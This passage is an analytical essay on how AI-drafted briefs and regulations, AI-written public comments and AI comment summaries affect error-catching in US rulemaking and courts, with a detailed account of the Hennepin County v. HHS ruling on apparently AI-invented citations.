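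Invented citations are a particular worry when the other side has no lawyer. A tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer is unlikely to look up the cases her landlord's lawyer cites, and she may not have access to all of them. That leaves only the judge to catch an error. When neither side has a lawyer, both may be using chatbots. The database shows that people who represent themselves often file invented citations, but it doesn't show how often they receive them.

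The count is probably least complete for real cases that a brief misdescribes. Courts have begun to see more of these errors. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In a Delaware case that November, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from made-up quotations but left the false statements of law in his brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The judge in *Couvrette* had already called a similar correction a cover-up, because the lawyer had deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they were supposed to support.

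In the Colombian study, models cited about 28 real laws wrongly for every law they invented, whereas invented citations are the most common error in Charlotin's database. The two sources cover different countries and kinds of text, and the Colombian models could not look anything up, so the ratio in American briefs may be much lower. But part of the difference is surely due to detection, because misdescribed cases are harder to spot and opposing lawyers can disagree about what a real case means.

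Software could take over the easy part, confirming that cited cases exist. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that an AI checker built on GPT-5 caught every nonexistent case in a test. In the fuller results from Liu and colleagues, it caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. The checker also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes in briefs that lawyers had written before ChatGPT existed.

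A court could run such a checker on every brief, whether or not anyone had complained. Three federal appeals courts already use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural and technical requirements, according to InternetUA. Adding a search for nonexistent cases would protect both tenants without lawyers and companies with large legal teams. The court would still need someone to investigate each warning, because some would be false alarms.

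## Can public comments catch errors in AI-drafted rules?

Unlike a lawyer's brief, which nearly always has an opponent who wants to discredit it, a proposed rule may have thousands of critics or none. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, lists how many comments were made on ten randomly selected proposed tax regulations. One drew 11,050 comments, but half drew 11 or fewer, including one that drew none.

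Suppose the Transportation Department uses a language model to draft a rule that lets bus companies inspect their brakes half as often. The preamble relies on a study showing that less frequent inspections don't cause more crashes, but the model invented the study and nobody in the department looked it up.

### From proposal to final rule

If the rule is significant, White House reviewers see the draft before the public does, along with the department's estimate of costs and benefits. They could catch the error, but they have many drafts to read and may not look up the sources. The department then publishes the proposal and preamble in the Federal Register and opens an online file, called a docket, for comments and supporting documents. A passengers' group could then search for the brake study and fail to find it. The group could not check a crash estimate this way if the department never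 posted the data behind it.

The median comment period for the ten tax regulations was 61.5 days. That is plenty of time to look up one study, but a group that suspects the proposal has left something out has a much harder task, because it must learn the whole subject in that time.

After the deadline, the department must consider the relevant points and answer the significant ones, or risk losing in court. It does not have to change the rule. It could admit that the study does not exist, cite a real one and go ahead, which is reasonable if the real study supports the rule.

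The final rule, which must normally appear at least 30 days before it takes effect, can contain errors that no commenter had a chance to see. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to compare proposed and final rules from 44 federal agencies. Its totals imply that about 44% of the requirements in the final rules had no counterpart in the proposals. Some of these were probably rewordings that the software failed to match, and others were changes that commenters had asked for. If a final rule strays too far from its proposal, the agency has to hold a new round of comments. This mainly protects people against surprise requirements, and less against an invented study in the agency's answers to comments, which the public first reads in the final preamble.

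### Rules that skip the comment period

The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies issue a rule without asking for comments first if they have "good cause", which means the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, as in an emergency. A direct final rule, meant for uncontroversial changes, takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects in time. If somebody does, the agency normally withdraws the rule and starts the ordinary procedure. One objection can therefore stop a faulty rule, but only if a reader finds the error in a document that the agency has presented as routine.

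The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can also issue a temporary regulation without first taking public comment. It must publish a proposed regulation at the same time, and the temporary one expires after three years. Taxpayers may have to obey a mistaken rule while they are still writing comments about it.

It is hard to say how often agencies use these exceptions. IRS officials told GAO that they had no data on how often they used notice and comment. All ten regulations in GAO's sample went through it, but GAO drew the sample from proposed regulations, so the sample excluded any regulation issued without a proposal.

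Spangher and colleagues collected 22,400 final rules from 2016 to 2026 but only 17,198 proposals. If each proposal led to at most one final rule, at least 5,202 final rules, or 23%, would have no proposal in the data. The share that skipped the comment period could be well above or below that. It could be lower because some of the rules may have been proposed before 2016, and because an agency can finalise one proposal in two parts, as the IRS did with a rule on digital assets. It could be higher because agencies abandon some proposals, so fewer than 17,198 of them led to final rules.

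### Do comments change rules?

Researchers disagree about how much influence comments have, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the competing findings to the complexity of federal rulemaking. The *DOCKET* figures are among the more encouraging. When an agency modified a provision, 10.8% of the comments on it contained wording that the agency used in the final rule, and the agency adopted the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions that the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

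These figures leave out comments on provisions that the agency kept or dropped, so they don't measure the odds that a comment will change a rule. The totals imply that agencies kept 49% of proposed requirements unchanged, dropped 43% and modified only 8%. An agency may also have planned a change before it read the comment that asked for it.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that public comments catch errors. It studied 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned, so the agency must often have had other reasons for them.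 Fan and Yao also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no matching change in the rule's text.

These figures don't measure what happens to a comment about a bad citation. Spangher and colleagues tracked what rules require people to do, and left the reasoning in preambles for later research. A comment that exposes the brake study may well be more likely to succeed than one opposing the policy, because the department gains nothing by defending a study that doesn't exist. But if the department deletes the citation and keeps the rule, a researcher who compares only the binding text will record that the comment had no effect.

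### Who checks the evidence?

Most commenters write about what a rule would do to them or to things they care about. In the *DOCKET* data, scientific or technical evidence was the main concern in 0.2% of comments from individuals, 14.7% of those from industry and 13.6% of those from expert organisations. Earlier research by Yackee and Yackee, which Fan and Yao summarise, found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and others did not.

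Public comments may not catch the error in the brake rule. Bus companies employ engineers who might realise that they have never heard of the study, but the companies have little reason to object because the study saves them money. Passengers do have a reason to object, but they probably have no engineer to spot the error.

Published tax rules have a similar gap. GAO examined the economic analysis behind four final regulations and found that three of them extended tax benefits to more taxpayers without an estimate of the lost revenue. Treasury officials say they don't have to provide one. Companies that become eligible for a tax break under a rule are unlikely to submit comments asking for the missing estimate.

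Rival groups do check each other's evidence on contentious rules, as Lupia and McCubbins expected. In August 2025 the EPA proposed to reconsider its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. A coalition of states and local governments submitted new data to dispute the proposal's scientific claims and sources. They filed after the deadline, citing a court decision that had upheld the EPA's choice to consider late comments. This dispute was not about AI drafting, but the same lawyers and scientists would have noticed an invented study.

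There is no publicly known case in which a comment exposed a factual or citation error in a proposed rule suspected of being AI-written. This doesn't show that comments fail, because agencies seldom say which proposals a model helped to write, and a commenter who finds a false reference may report it without linking it to AI. The nearest example came from a lawsuit. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) covers a ruling against the federal health department over fake and misinterpreted studies in invitations to apply for grants, not in a proposed rule.

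### When AI writes the comments

Agencies received floods of comments before chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The agency received about 25 million comments, many of them from campaigns that gave supporters a text to submit. In earlier work, Handan-Nader, one of the *DOCKET* researchers, traced about 1,200 links between individual comments and the FCC's answers, or roughly one for every 20,000 comments.

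Software can group copies of a form letter, so staff need to read the letter only once. This doesn't work when a language model words each copy differently. Febrizio (2023) showed that ChatGPT could write a convincing comment on a Labor Department proposal with minimal prompting, though he thought existing safeguards would keep the system from being overwhelmed. IRS officials have since encountered the problem and told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are all making the same point.

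Their example was the 2023 proposal on digital assets, which has 44,821 comments on the government's website. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written text. The IRS has no way of identifying AI-written comments and no policy on them. Officials said the volume had not substantially delayed the rule, because they had enough staff at the time.

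Measured evidence from 2025 and 2026 is limited, and a large number of comments proves little. In 2025, an air-quality agency in Southern California received 20,000 comments against a proposal to encourage heat pumps, far more than usual. According to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), the agency doubted that the comments were authentic, and its executive director received an email thanking him for his "opposition" to a rule. Someone seems to have used his name, a kind of fraud that people can also commit without AI.

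The official comment counts were unreliable until recently. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that anyone who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this, the count on one docket jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. In September 2026, the government removed the question about how many people a commenter represented. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that dockets on the site rarely reach 100,000 comments.

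A better-supported worry is that AI comments will look real but add little. Spangher and colleagues asked five models, the newest of them GPT-5, to comment on proposals in 558 dockets. Between 65% and 80% of the models' stylistic features matched those of real comments on the same proposal, but only 18% to 30% of their claims did. Procedural arguments made up 60% of the claims by one model, GPT-5-mini, compared with 16% of people's claims. Only 0.8% of the model's claims drew on experience, compared with 5.8% of people's. A mechanic, for example, can tell the department from experience how quickly a bus wears out its brake pads, which a chatbot can't do.

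The same experiment suggests how AI could help people find errors. Real commenters addressed 46% of the provisions in a docket, while the models addressed 78% to 99% in most tests. A passengers' group could therefore use a model to read the half of a proposal that nobody else discusses. More than half of the models' claims made new points about topics that people had raised. Some of those points may have identified real errors that everyone missed, and others may have been padding. The researchers measured how closely the models resembled people, so their results cannot distinguish the two.

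Looking up sources is a more promising use of AI. If the AI checker that found every nonexistent case in the Princeton test had access to scientific journals instead of court opinions, a charity could run it on the preamble to every rule that affects its members. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies publish AI-generated, plain-English explanations of each proposal, tied to the underlying records. This could help people who now leave commenting to well-funded groups that do it regularly. An explanation from the same agency could also repeat the proposal's mistakes, so the links to the original records would matter more than the explanation itself.

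### When AI reads the comments

Agencies have long had others do much of the sorting of public comments. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, recalled contractors who photocopied comments, clipped them out and put them into categories. He thinks software now does this sorting quickly and rather effectively.

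At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Stephen Lee describes two of them in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The IRS had no such tool in January 2026, and its lawyers said they would first have to assess whether AI analysis would satisfy the law.

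Outsiders have had to sue to learn more. In July 2025, Student Defense, a legal group that represents students, asked the Education Department for records on whether and how it used AI to analyse comments. The department did not respond, and the group sued on 2 October (Student Defense, 2025). Democracy Forward sued HUD, the White House budget office, the federal personnel office and the agency that runs the government's shared technology for their guidance to staff and for officials' AI prompts and the responses. The personnel office's director, Scott Kupor, had suggested using AI to summarise comments.

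The instructions given to a model that screens comments can determine which ones an official sees. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned in Government Executive that officials could tell a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He offered no evidence that anyone had done so. A comment about a false citation is more likely to be screened out by an instruction that wasn't meant to exclude it.

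### How a summary loses the one comment that matters

Suppose 10,000 people comment on the brake proposal. Of these, 8,999 oppose the rule because they fear more crashes, 1,000 support it, and one, a retired engineer, reports that the study doesn't exist. A tool that correctly labels every comment as support or opposition will report 90% opposition. The engineer's comment is counted in that 90%, so the official learns nothing about the study.

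High accuracy at this task is therefore not very reassuring. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. On 150 comments that people had labelled, the models identified support or opposition correctly 93% to 96% of the time on average, but they disagreed about what the arguments were. Mistral's model sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes and GPT-5.4 into 237. The lists of themes had very few labels in common, partly because the models used different words for the same idea. The models agreed more when the researchers supplied a fixed list of 17 categories, but Najera and colleagues concluded that the list had suppressed the deeper disagreements without resolving them.

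Summaries also tend to drop unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 people's opinions about public questions and found that the models' summaries under-represented minority positions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that political bias in models' summaries of parliamentary debates came mainly from omissions rather than misstatements. The engineer is the only commenter making his point, so a summary may leave it out, and an official who reads a fair-sounding summary would have no sign that it is missing.

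Grouping near-copies creates another trap. One common method, MinHash, estimates how many short runs of words two texts share. Suppose a campaign supplies a 300-word letter, which contains 298 runs of three words. The engineer signs it and adds a 15-word sentence about the study at the end. His version has 313 runs, and 298 of them match, so the similarity is

298 ÷ 313 = 0.95.

If the software treats everything above 0.9 as a copy and shows staff one example from each group, they will probably never see his sentence. To fix this, the software should also show whatever each sender added.

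### The case for a machine reader

Human readers overlook comments too. At three minutes each, the 44,821 comments on digital assets would take one person 2,241 hours to read, or 56 working weeks. Someone who has read the same complaint 5,000 times may not finish a letter that differs only in its last sentence. A model can read every comment separately and look for specific claims that the proposal contains a false fact, a bad calculation or a source that doesn't exist.

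Suppose ten of those comments identify real errors. A model flags nine of them, along with 2% of the others (about 896) by mistake. Staff then spend 45 hours reading the 905 flagged comments and find nine of the ten errors. Someone reading all 44,821 comments might find fewer because of exhaustion.

The *DOCKET* project shows that this kind of search can work at scale. Spangher and colleagues extracted 13.6 million claims from the comments and matched them with agencies' answers. On the net-neutrality docket, they recovered 88% of the links that Handan-Nader had found, and many more that the FCC had not cited by number. But they were searching for comments that the agency had answered, and finding one that everybody overlooked would be a harder test. An agency could run that test on an old docket by planting comments about known errors and checking which ones its software flags for an official.

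The software must also be able to read the files. Only about 71% of the *DOCKET* comments were usable after processing, partly because some PDFs were unreadable. This could exclude the most useful comments, since organisations often put their detailed criticism in attachments. In the EPA comments that Fan and Yao collected, 57% consisted of attachments alone. They recovered the text of 92% of a sample, so agencies can fix most of this problem with some effort.

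A model is less trustworthy when it decides how much weight comments deserve. *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 received the substantive comments on a Transportation Department proposal about airline refunds and drafted a final rule. The draft gave too much weight to how many commenters held a view and too little to their evidence. This is a serious mistake because the law does not ask agencies to count comments, and one engineer who is right about a study should outweigh any number of form letters. Claude 3.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may weigh evidence better. AEI was more hopeful about summaries, which it thought could save staff a lot of time.

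### Answers that nobody thought about

Even if the engineer's comment reaches the department, the same model may draft the reply. Aida's symposium paper *Ticking the Boxes* argues that an agency could appear more responsive than ever by answering every comment in detail, even if nobody there had read the best comments in full. She thinks writing an answer has value in itself. An employee who has to defend the brake study will probably look for it, and may start to have doubts when she can't find it, but an official who only approves a finished reply can skip the search.

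Critics of the existing procedure would reply that agencies often make up their minds before comments arrive, and that employees also write dismissive answers. Aida accepts that this may happen but thinks AI could make it worse. Her example is an AI told to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager can give an employee the same order, but the employee may object if they learn that a critic is right.

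A model might also flag a problem if someone asked it to check the engineer's claim before replying. A reader can therefore judge the agency's good faith better from the instruction given to the model than from the polished answer. Aida proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI in the procedure, and perhaps which models and prompts they used. Commenters usually see only the final preamble, where an answer that an official worked out herself can look the same as one she merely approved.

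## What do courts do when AI-drafted rules are challenged?

If the Transportation Department keeps the invented brake study in its final rule, the passengers' group can sue. A federal judge will then decide whether the department considered the matter reasonably and explained its decision, not whether halving the inspections is a good idea. If it did not, she can cancel the rule.

### What counts as a bad reason

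This test, arbitrary-and-capricious review, took its modern form in 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a Supreme Court case about car safety. The Transportation Department had told carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. After a change of president, it dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could detach and leave off. The Court ruled against the department because, even if detachable belts were useless, that was no reason to give up on airbags, and the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

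Judges took from the case the rule that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not mean it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or makes a decision so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it. An agency that changes its policy must also acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, though it doesn't have to prove the new policy is better.

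A rule that relies on the invented brake study is easy to challenge, because the department has no evidence for its central claim. The test also covers omissions, which were the department's mistake in *State Farm*. But somebody has to point out the omission, and judges usually refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period.

Misread evidence is harder to attack. If the model cites a real crash study and slightly overstates its findings, the department can reply that its experts read the study that way, and the judge is not allowed to substitute her own judgement for theirs. Judges also disregard mistakes that made no difference, so a rule whose preamble cites four sound studies and an invented fifth may well survive.

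Courts are better equipped to correct a misread statute than any other drafting error. Until 2024, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

### Reasons and records

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when making it. So if the department's lawyers find a real brake study after the passengers sue, the judge can't rely on it to uphold the rule. But the department can start again, cite the real study and issue the same rule, so the passengers' victory in court may only delay the rule.

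The judge checks the reasons against the administrative record, the documents that the agency had before it when it decided. This helps to expose invented sources, because nobody can produce a copy of a study that doesn't exist. It reveals much less about how the department wrote its preamble, because the agency assembles the record itself and normally leaves out internal drafts and discussions. It would probably leave out prompts and a model's first drafts too. The passengers could then see every source in the preamble, but not a prompt asking for evidence for fewer inspections.

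### Who can sue, and when

To have standing, a challenger must show that the agency caused it actual or imminent harm that a court can remedy. Bus companies could easily show this if a rule doubled their inspections, but they won't sue over a rule that halves them. A passenger challenging that rule would have to show that it puts her in danger. If her yearly chance of injury has risen from ten in a million to eleven, a judge may consider the increase too small to count, even though it means ten more injuries a year across ten million passengers. Errors that favour the regulated companies can therefore stay out of court even when they do a lot of harm to other people.

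Challengers must also target a final action, one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A memo that a model drafted to advise an official is not final. Even a final policy may not be ripe for review, because a judge may prefer to wait until the agency has applied it to somebody. But challengers who wait may miss the deadline to sue. They generally have six years after a rule injures them, but only 60 days for many rules under the Clean Air Act.

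### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

In the summer of 2026, a judge applied these tests to two documents from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that AI had apparently helped to write. HHS runs a programme that pays local governments and charities to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress gave the programme $101 million for the year. Three-quarters of the project money had to go to repeating programmes that rigorous studies had proved effective, and the rest to testing new ones. Congress set aside a separate $35 million for teaching abstinence.

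On 23 June, HHS published two notices inviting grant applications on new terms. Grantees would have to teach "sexual risk avoidance", which in practice meant abstinence, and "body literacy", or how a healthy body works. Their programmes would also have to fit the department's priorities, which ruled out content that "normalizes" teenage sex. Three days later HHS cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants without advance notice, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). On 14 July two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a sex-education charity, sued.

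Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be entirely invented. For the other three, the author had published nothing in the journal named but had published something with a similar title elsewhere. The plaintiffs set out these results in their main brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026).

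Those real articles would not have helped HHS much. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Another reviewed fertility-tracking methods of family planning, and HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

The plaintiffs inferred from these mistakes that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices. They had no prompt, early draft or witness to prove it. The inference is still a good one, because a model that predicts likely words would be expected to combine a real author with a nearly correct title and the wrong journal. A careless employee could garble one reference this way, but five out of seven would be remarkable. The plaintiffs did not need to prove that HHS had used AI, because their legal point was that the evidence did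 not exist. They made that point in one paragraph, within one of six arguments that the policy was arbitrary.

The government's lawyers mainly argued that the court should not hear the case. In HHS's *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), they argued that the cancelled grants were contracts, so disputes over them belonged in a different court, and that the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge notices they had not applied under. They added that the notices were not final, because HHS had not yet awarded any money, and that the law left the choice of grantees to the department.

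The defendants defended the policy's reasons in about two pages, which did not mention the citations. They wrote that a new administration may change its priorities and that a full discussion was impossible in an emergency. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) pointed out that HHS did not deny adopting a new policy in the middle of a five-year funding cycle.

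### What the judge decided

Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August, 57 days after HHS published the notices. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he held that the grantees could challenge the notices without applying, because the new terms excluded their programmes and the law does not require a futile application. He also found that the notices were final because they set the conditions for getting money, even though HHS had not yet chosen the winners, and that the choice was not the department's alone because Congress had said what kinds of programme the money was for.

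Cooper then found the policy likely to be arbitrary on several grounds. HHS had not explained what "normalizing" teenage sex meant, so grantees had to guess. It had given no evidence for requiring every programme to teach abstinence, and had admitted in its own notice to a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. It had ignored the difficulty of preventing teenage pregnancy without talking about sex. It had also cut the main grants from five years to two and stopped mentioning its own review of which programmes work, without acknowledging either change.

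His remark about AI is one sentence in the passage on body literacy. He wrote that the notices cite studies that "appear" not to exist or not to support the notices' claims, and he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI. The plaintiffs would almost certainly have won even if all seven citations had been accurate, so the case doesn't establish that an invented study is enough by itself for a court to strike down a policy.

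Press coverage could leave a different impression. Vohnoutka's (2026) report was headlined "Community Health Grants Spared For Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources", but the grants were not exactly spared, either.

The hearing showed how the rule from *Chenery* works. The government's lawyer said not every programme would have to address abstinence or body literacy, and grantees could discuss teenage sex in an age-appropriate way. Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, but he refused to consider them because they came from a lawyer and not from the agency, whose notices said otherwise.

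The government's case may have been weak partly because it had ten days to answer the lawsuit and had not yet produced the full administrative record. Cooper warned that his conclusions were tentative. A fuller record might contain better evidence for some of the new requirements, but it could not include the two articles that were invented.

### Why the cancelled grants stayed cancelled

In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until his final ruling but did not restore the cancelled grants. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the federal government to the Court of Federal Claims, and it was unclear whether these grants counted as contracts. If Cooper ordered HHS to pay and a higher court disagreed, the government might never get the money back.

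SIECUS had no contract with the government, so the Tucker Act probably did not block its claim. But its main loss was membership fees, and Cooper did not consider that loss serious enough for an emergency order. The grantees' losses were serious enough, since Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had begun laying off staff and King County expected to run out of money for a three-year study within two months. Cooper would not combine SIECUS's stronger legal claim with the grantees' more urgent need.

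A successful alarm thus stopped HHS from using its new terms but left 53 projects without their grants. The plaintiffs were also unusually well placed to raise the alarm because they had lost money overnight, had lawyers, and had only seven articles in the notices to check.

On 2 September the plaintiffs asked Cooper to make HHS hold the unspent funds. An *Order* (2025) in an earlier family-planning case explains that such requests are urgent because unspent funds can revert to the Treasury, and a court can no longer reach them once an agency has committed them to another purpose. Georgetown Law's list of major filings ends on 16 September with the plaintiffs' last argument on this request, and includes no appeal.

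The government has meanwhile tried to limit the *Hennepin County* ruling. In *Defendants' Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026), it argued that the ruling does not help a family-planning association that is challenging a different HHS funding notice. HHS had cancelled no grants and scored no applications in the association's case, the government wrote, so the dispute was not ripe. It also stressed that the notice itself contained the necessary qualifications, such as "to the extent permitted by applicable law". A language model can easily add such phrases to every paragraph it drafts.

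HHS has also shown that a policy can survive a loss in court. In October 2025, another judge cancelled an earlier notice, partly because the department had not explained several of its terms. The department then put those same terms into the June notices.

### Other rulings on machine-assisted decisions

The judge in the case of the humanities grants reviewed with ChatGPT ruled partly on the ground that DOGE's officials lacked the authority to direct the cuts. A decision by someone without authority is unlawful however good the reasons are. Challengers can therefore use this argument against a decision produced largely by a model, if they can show that the official with the legal power did not really decide. The argument won't help if that official signed the document, even after a quick look.

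Canada's Federal Court considered a related argument in 2023, in *Haghshenas v. Canada*. The immigration department had refused an Iranian man a work permit, and he objected to its use of Chinook, software that gathers information from applications for visa officers. The judge said that an officer had made the decision. He held that the court's job was to decide whether the decision was reasonable, even if AI had helped to produce it.

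The Chinook case is only a rough comparison, because Chinook was not a language model that wrote a rule. A better test might have come from Kémy Adé, a researcher whose refusal letter misstated her job, but the department reopened her file when her lawyer asked. Judges get few chances to rule on an agency's most embarrassing mistakes if the agency quietly fixes them first.

### The rules that nobody suspects

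Hennepin County's lawyers could suspect AI because the mistakes were in the footnotes. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that other challengers will have no such clues. According to the summary of her argument in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), a litigant who wants to challenge a rule because an agency misused AI must know that AI helped to write it. But agencies do not acknowledge using AI for particular rules, and readers may not recognise the text as machine-written, so people can have a legal claim without knowing it.

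The presumption of regularity makes this gap harder to close. Courts assume that officials did their duty properly unless a challenger presents clear evidence to the contrary. In *Morgan v. United States*, a 1936 case about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture could let his staff sift the evidence but had to consider it himself before setting the fees. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that the lower court should never have let the challengers question the Secretary about how he had considered the evidence.

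An official may have a duty to weigh the evidence, but outsiders can rarely ask whether she did. Later cases allow such questions mainly after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A challenger who suspects that nobody read the preamble therefore needs some evidence of that before a judge will help her look for more.

Dooling accepts that the public has never known who writes regulations. A given paragraph may have come from a junior lawyer or an industry group. She thinks this secrecy was perhaps acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI undermines it completely. She argues that AI can legitimately help with a rule, but that people must make the policy decisions.

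An agency may use a model only to tidy the prose of a rule that its engineers argued about for months, but outsiders can't distinguish this agency from one where nobody thought about the rule at all. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their jobs properly in both cases. If officials properly weighed the evidence for 70 of 100 AI-drafted rules and approved the other 30 unread, the presumption would be wrong for 30 rules. If somebody then found an invented study in three of those 30, challengers would have grounds to question the presumption for only those three. Running every draft through a citation checker might remove those grounds too, although officials still would not have read the rules.

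### Does it matter who wrote the reasons?

One reply to Dooling is that courts should judge an agency's reasons, whoever or whatever wrote them. Jones and Ünel think this is roughly what courts will do. They note that nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act bans computational tools. If a final rule has evidence behind it, answers the significant comments and makes sense on its face, they expect judges not to examine how the agency used AI unless something else makes them suspicious. A judge who already doubts the agency's reasons may count its heavy use of AI against it.

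This approach has much in its favor. An invented study is worthless whether a chatbot or a person made it up. A sound rule on brakes protects passengers whoever drafted it, so judges who struck down rules because of their authorship would lose some good ones. *Hennepin County* also shows that challengers can win without proving that a model wrote anything. Dooling's information gap is a serious obstacle to a lawsuit about the use of AI, but a much smaller one to a lawsuit about bad evidence.

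Judges defer to an agency's reasons rather than assessing them from scratch, partly because they assume that people with expertise have weighed the evidence. Suppose the crash data on buses could support either yearly or twice-yearly inspections. If the department's engineers studied the data and chose yearly inspections, a judge has good reason to accept their choice. But if someone prompted a model to justify yearly inspections and nobody checked its argument, there was no expert judgement to defer to, even though the rule's preamble could be the same word for word.

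Courts can also reject an agency's decision when its stated reasons are not genuine. In 2019, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Secretary of Commerce had said that he wanted the data to help enforce voting-rights law. The Court concluded that the evidence could support adding the question, but that this explanation was contrived. The challengers had internal documents and testimony showing that he had wanted the question long before anyone offered that reason, and without them the Court might have accepted the explanation.

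Using a model raises a version of this problem even when the official is honest. Jones and Ünel point out that an employee who asks a model to justify its proposed standard can't confirm that the justification reflects how the model reached it. They suggest that an agency would have a stronger legal position if the model set out three possible standards, with the pros and cons of each, and officials chose between them. This would help in court only if the agency could show that officials had compared the options, which is one reason for proposals to make agencies disclose how they use AI.

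Judging the reasons given for a rule is therefore enough for courts to deal with errors that a challenger can demonstrate from the preamble and the record, but it doesn't justify deference to expert judgement that nobody exercised.

### How a preamble could pass without anyone weighing the reasons

Suppose an official has already decided to halve the brake inspections. She gives a model the old rule, the statute, the public comments and a summary of what courts require, and asks for a preamble that will survive a lawsuit. The draft acknowledges the change of policy, cites real studies, explains why each of two alternatives is worse, and answers every significant comment. She then has a second model attack the draft as a plaintiff's lawyer would, and the first model fills the gaps. After a citation checker confirms that every source exists, she reads the summary and signs.

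The finished preamble contains everything a judge would look for under *State Farm*, but the model never tested whether fewer inspections were safe, because the official had already given it the answer. She could ask the same model to write a second preamble that defends keeping the inspections as they are. If that one would also survive a lawsuit, the quality of the first is no evidence that she chose correctly.

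Even before AI, agencies wrote final rules to withstand litigation, as Jones and Ünel note. But that takes skilled people many hours, and it is harder when the facts are against the agency. A model could make it easier, and so weaken judicial review as a check on the facts.

Some made-up numbers show the effect. Of 100 proposed rules, 50 are supported by the evidence (good) and 50 are not (bad). Without AI, agencies can write a preamble that survives review for 45 of the good rules and 15 of the bad ones, so 75% of the 60 surviving rules are good. With AI, they can do so for 48 of the good rules and 40 of the bad ones. Only 55% of the 88 surviving rules are then good, slightly above the 50% among all proposed rules.

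Evidence from outside the agency is the main obstacle to this method. A model can avoid an awkward fact in its draft, but the official can't lawfully remove that fact from the record. Suppose the passengers' group submits repair logs from a state that halved its inspections and saw brake failures double. The preamble must then address the logs. The model may generate the explanation that the state's buses were unusually old, which a judge might accept. But if the logs show the same increase for new buses, the judge can see by reading them that they contradict this explanation. If the proposal had drawn no comments, she would have only the sources the model selected.

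## Do agencies and watchdogs act on complaints?

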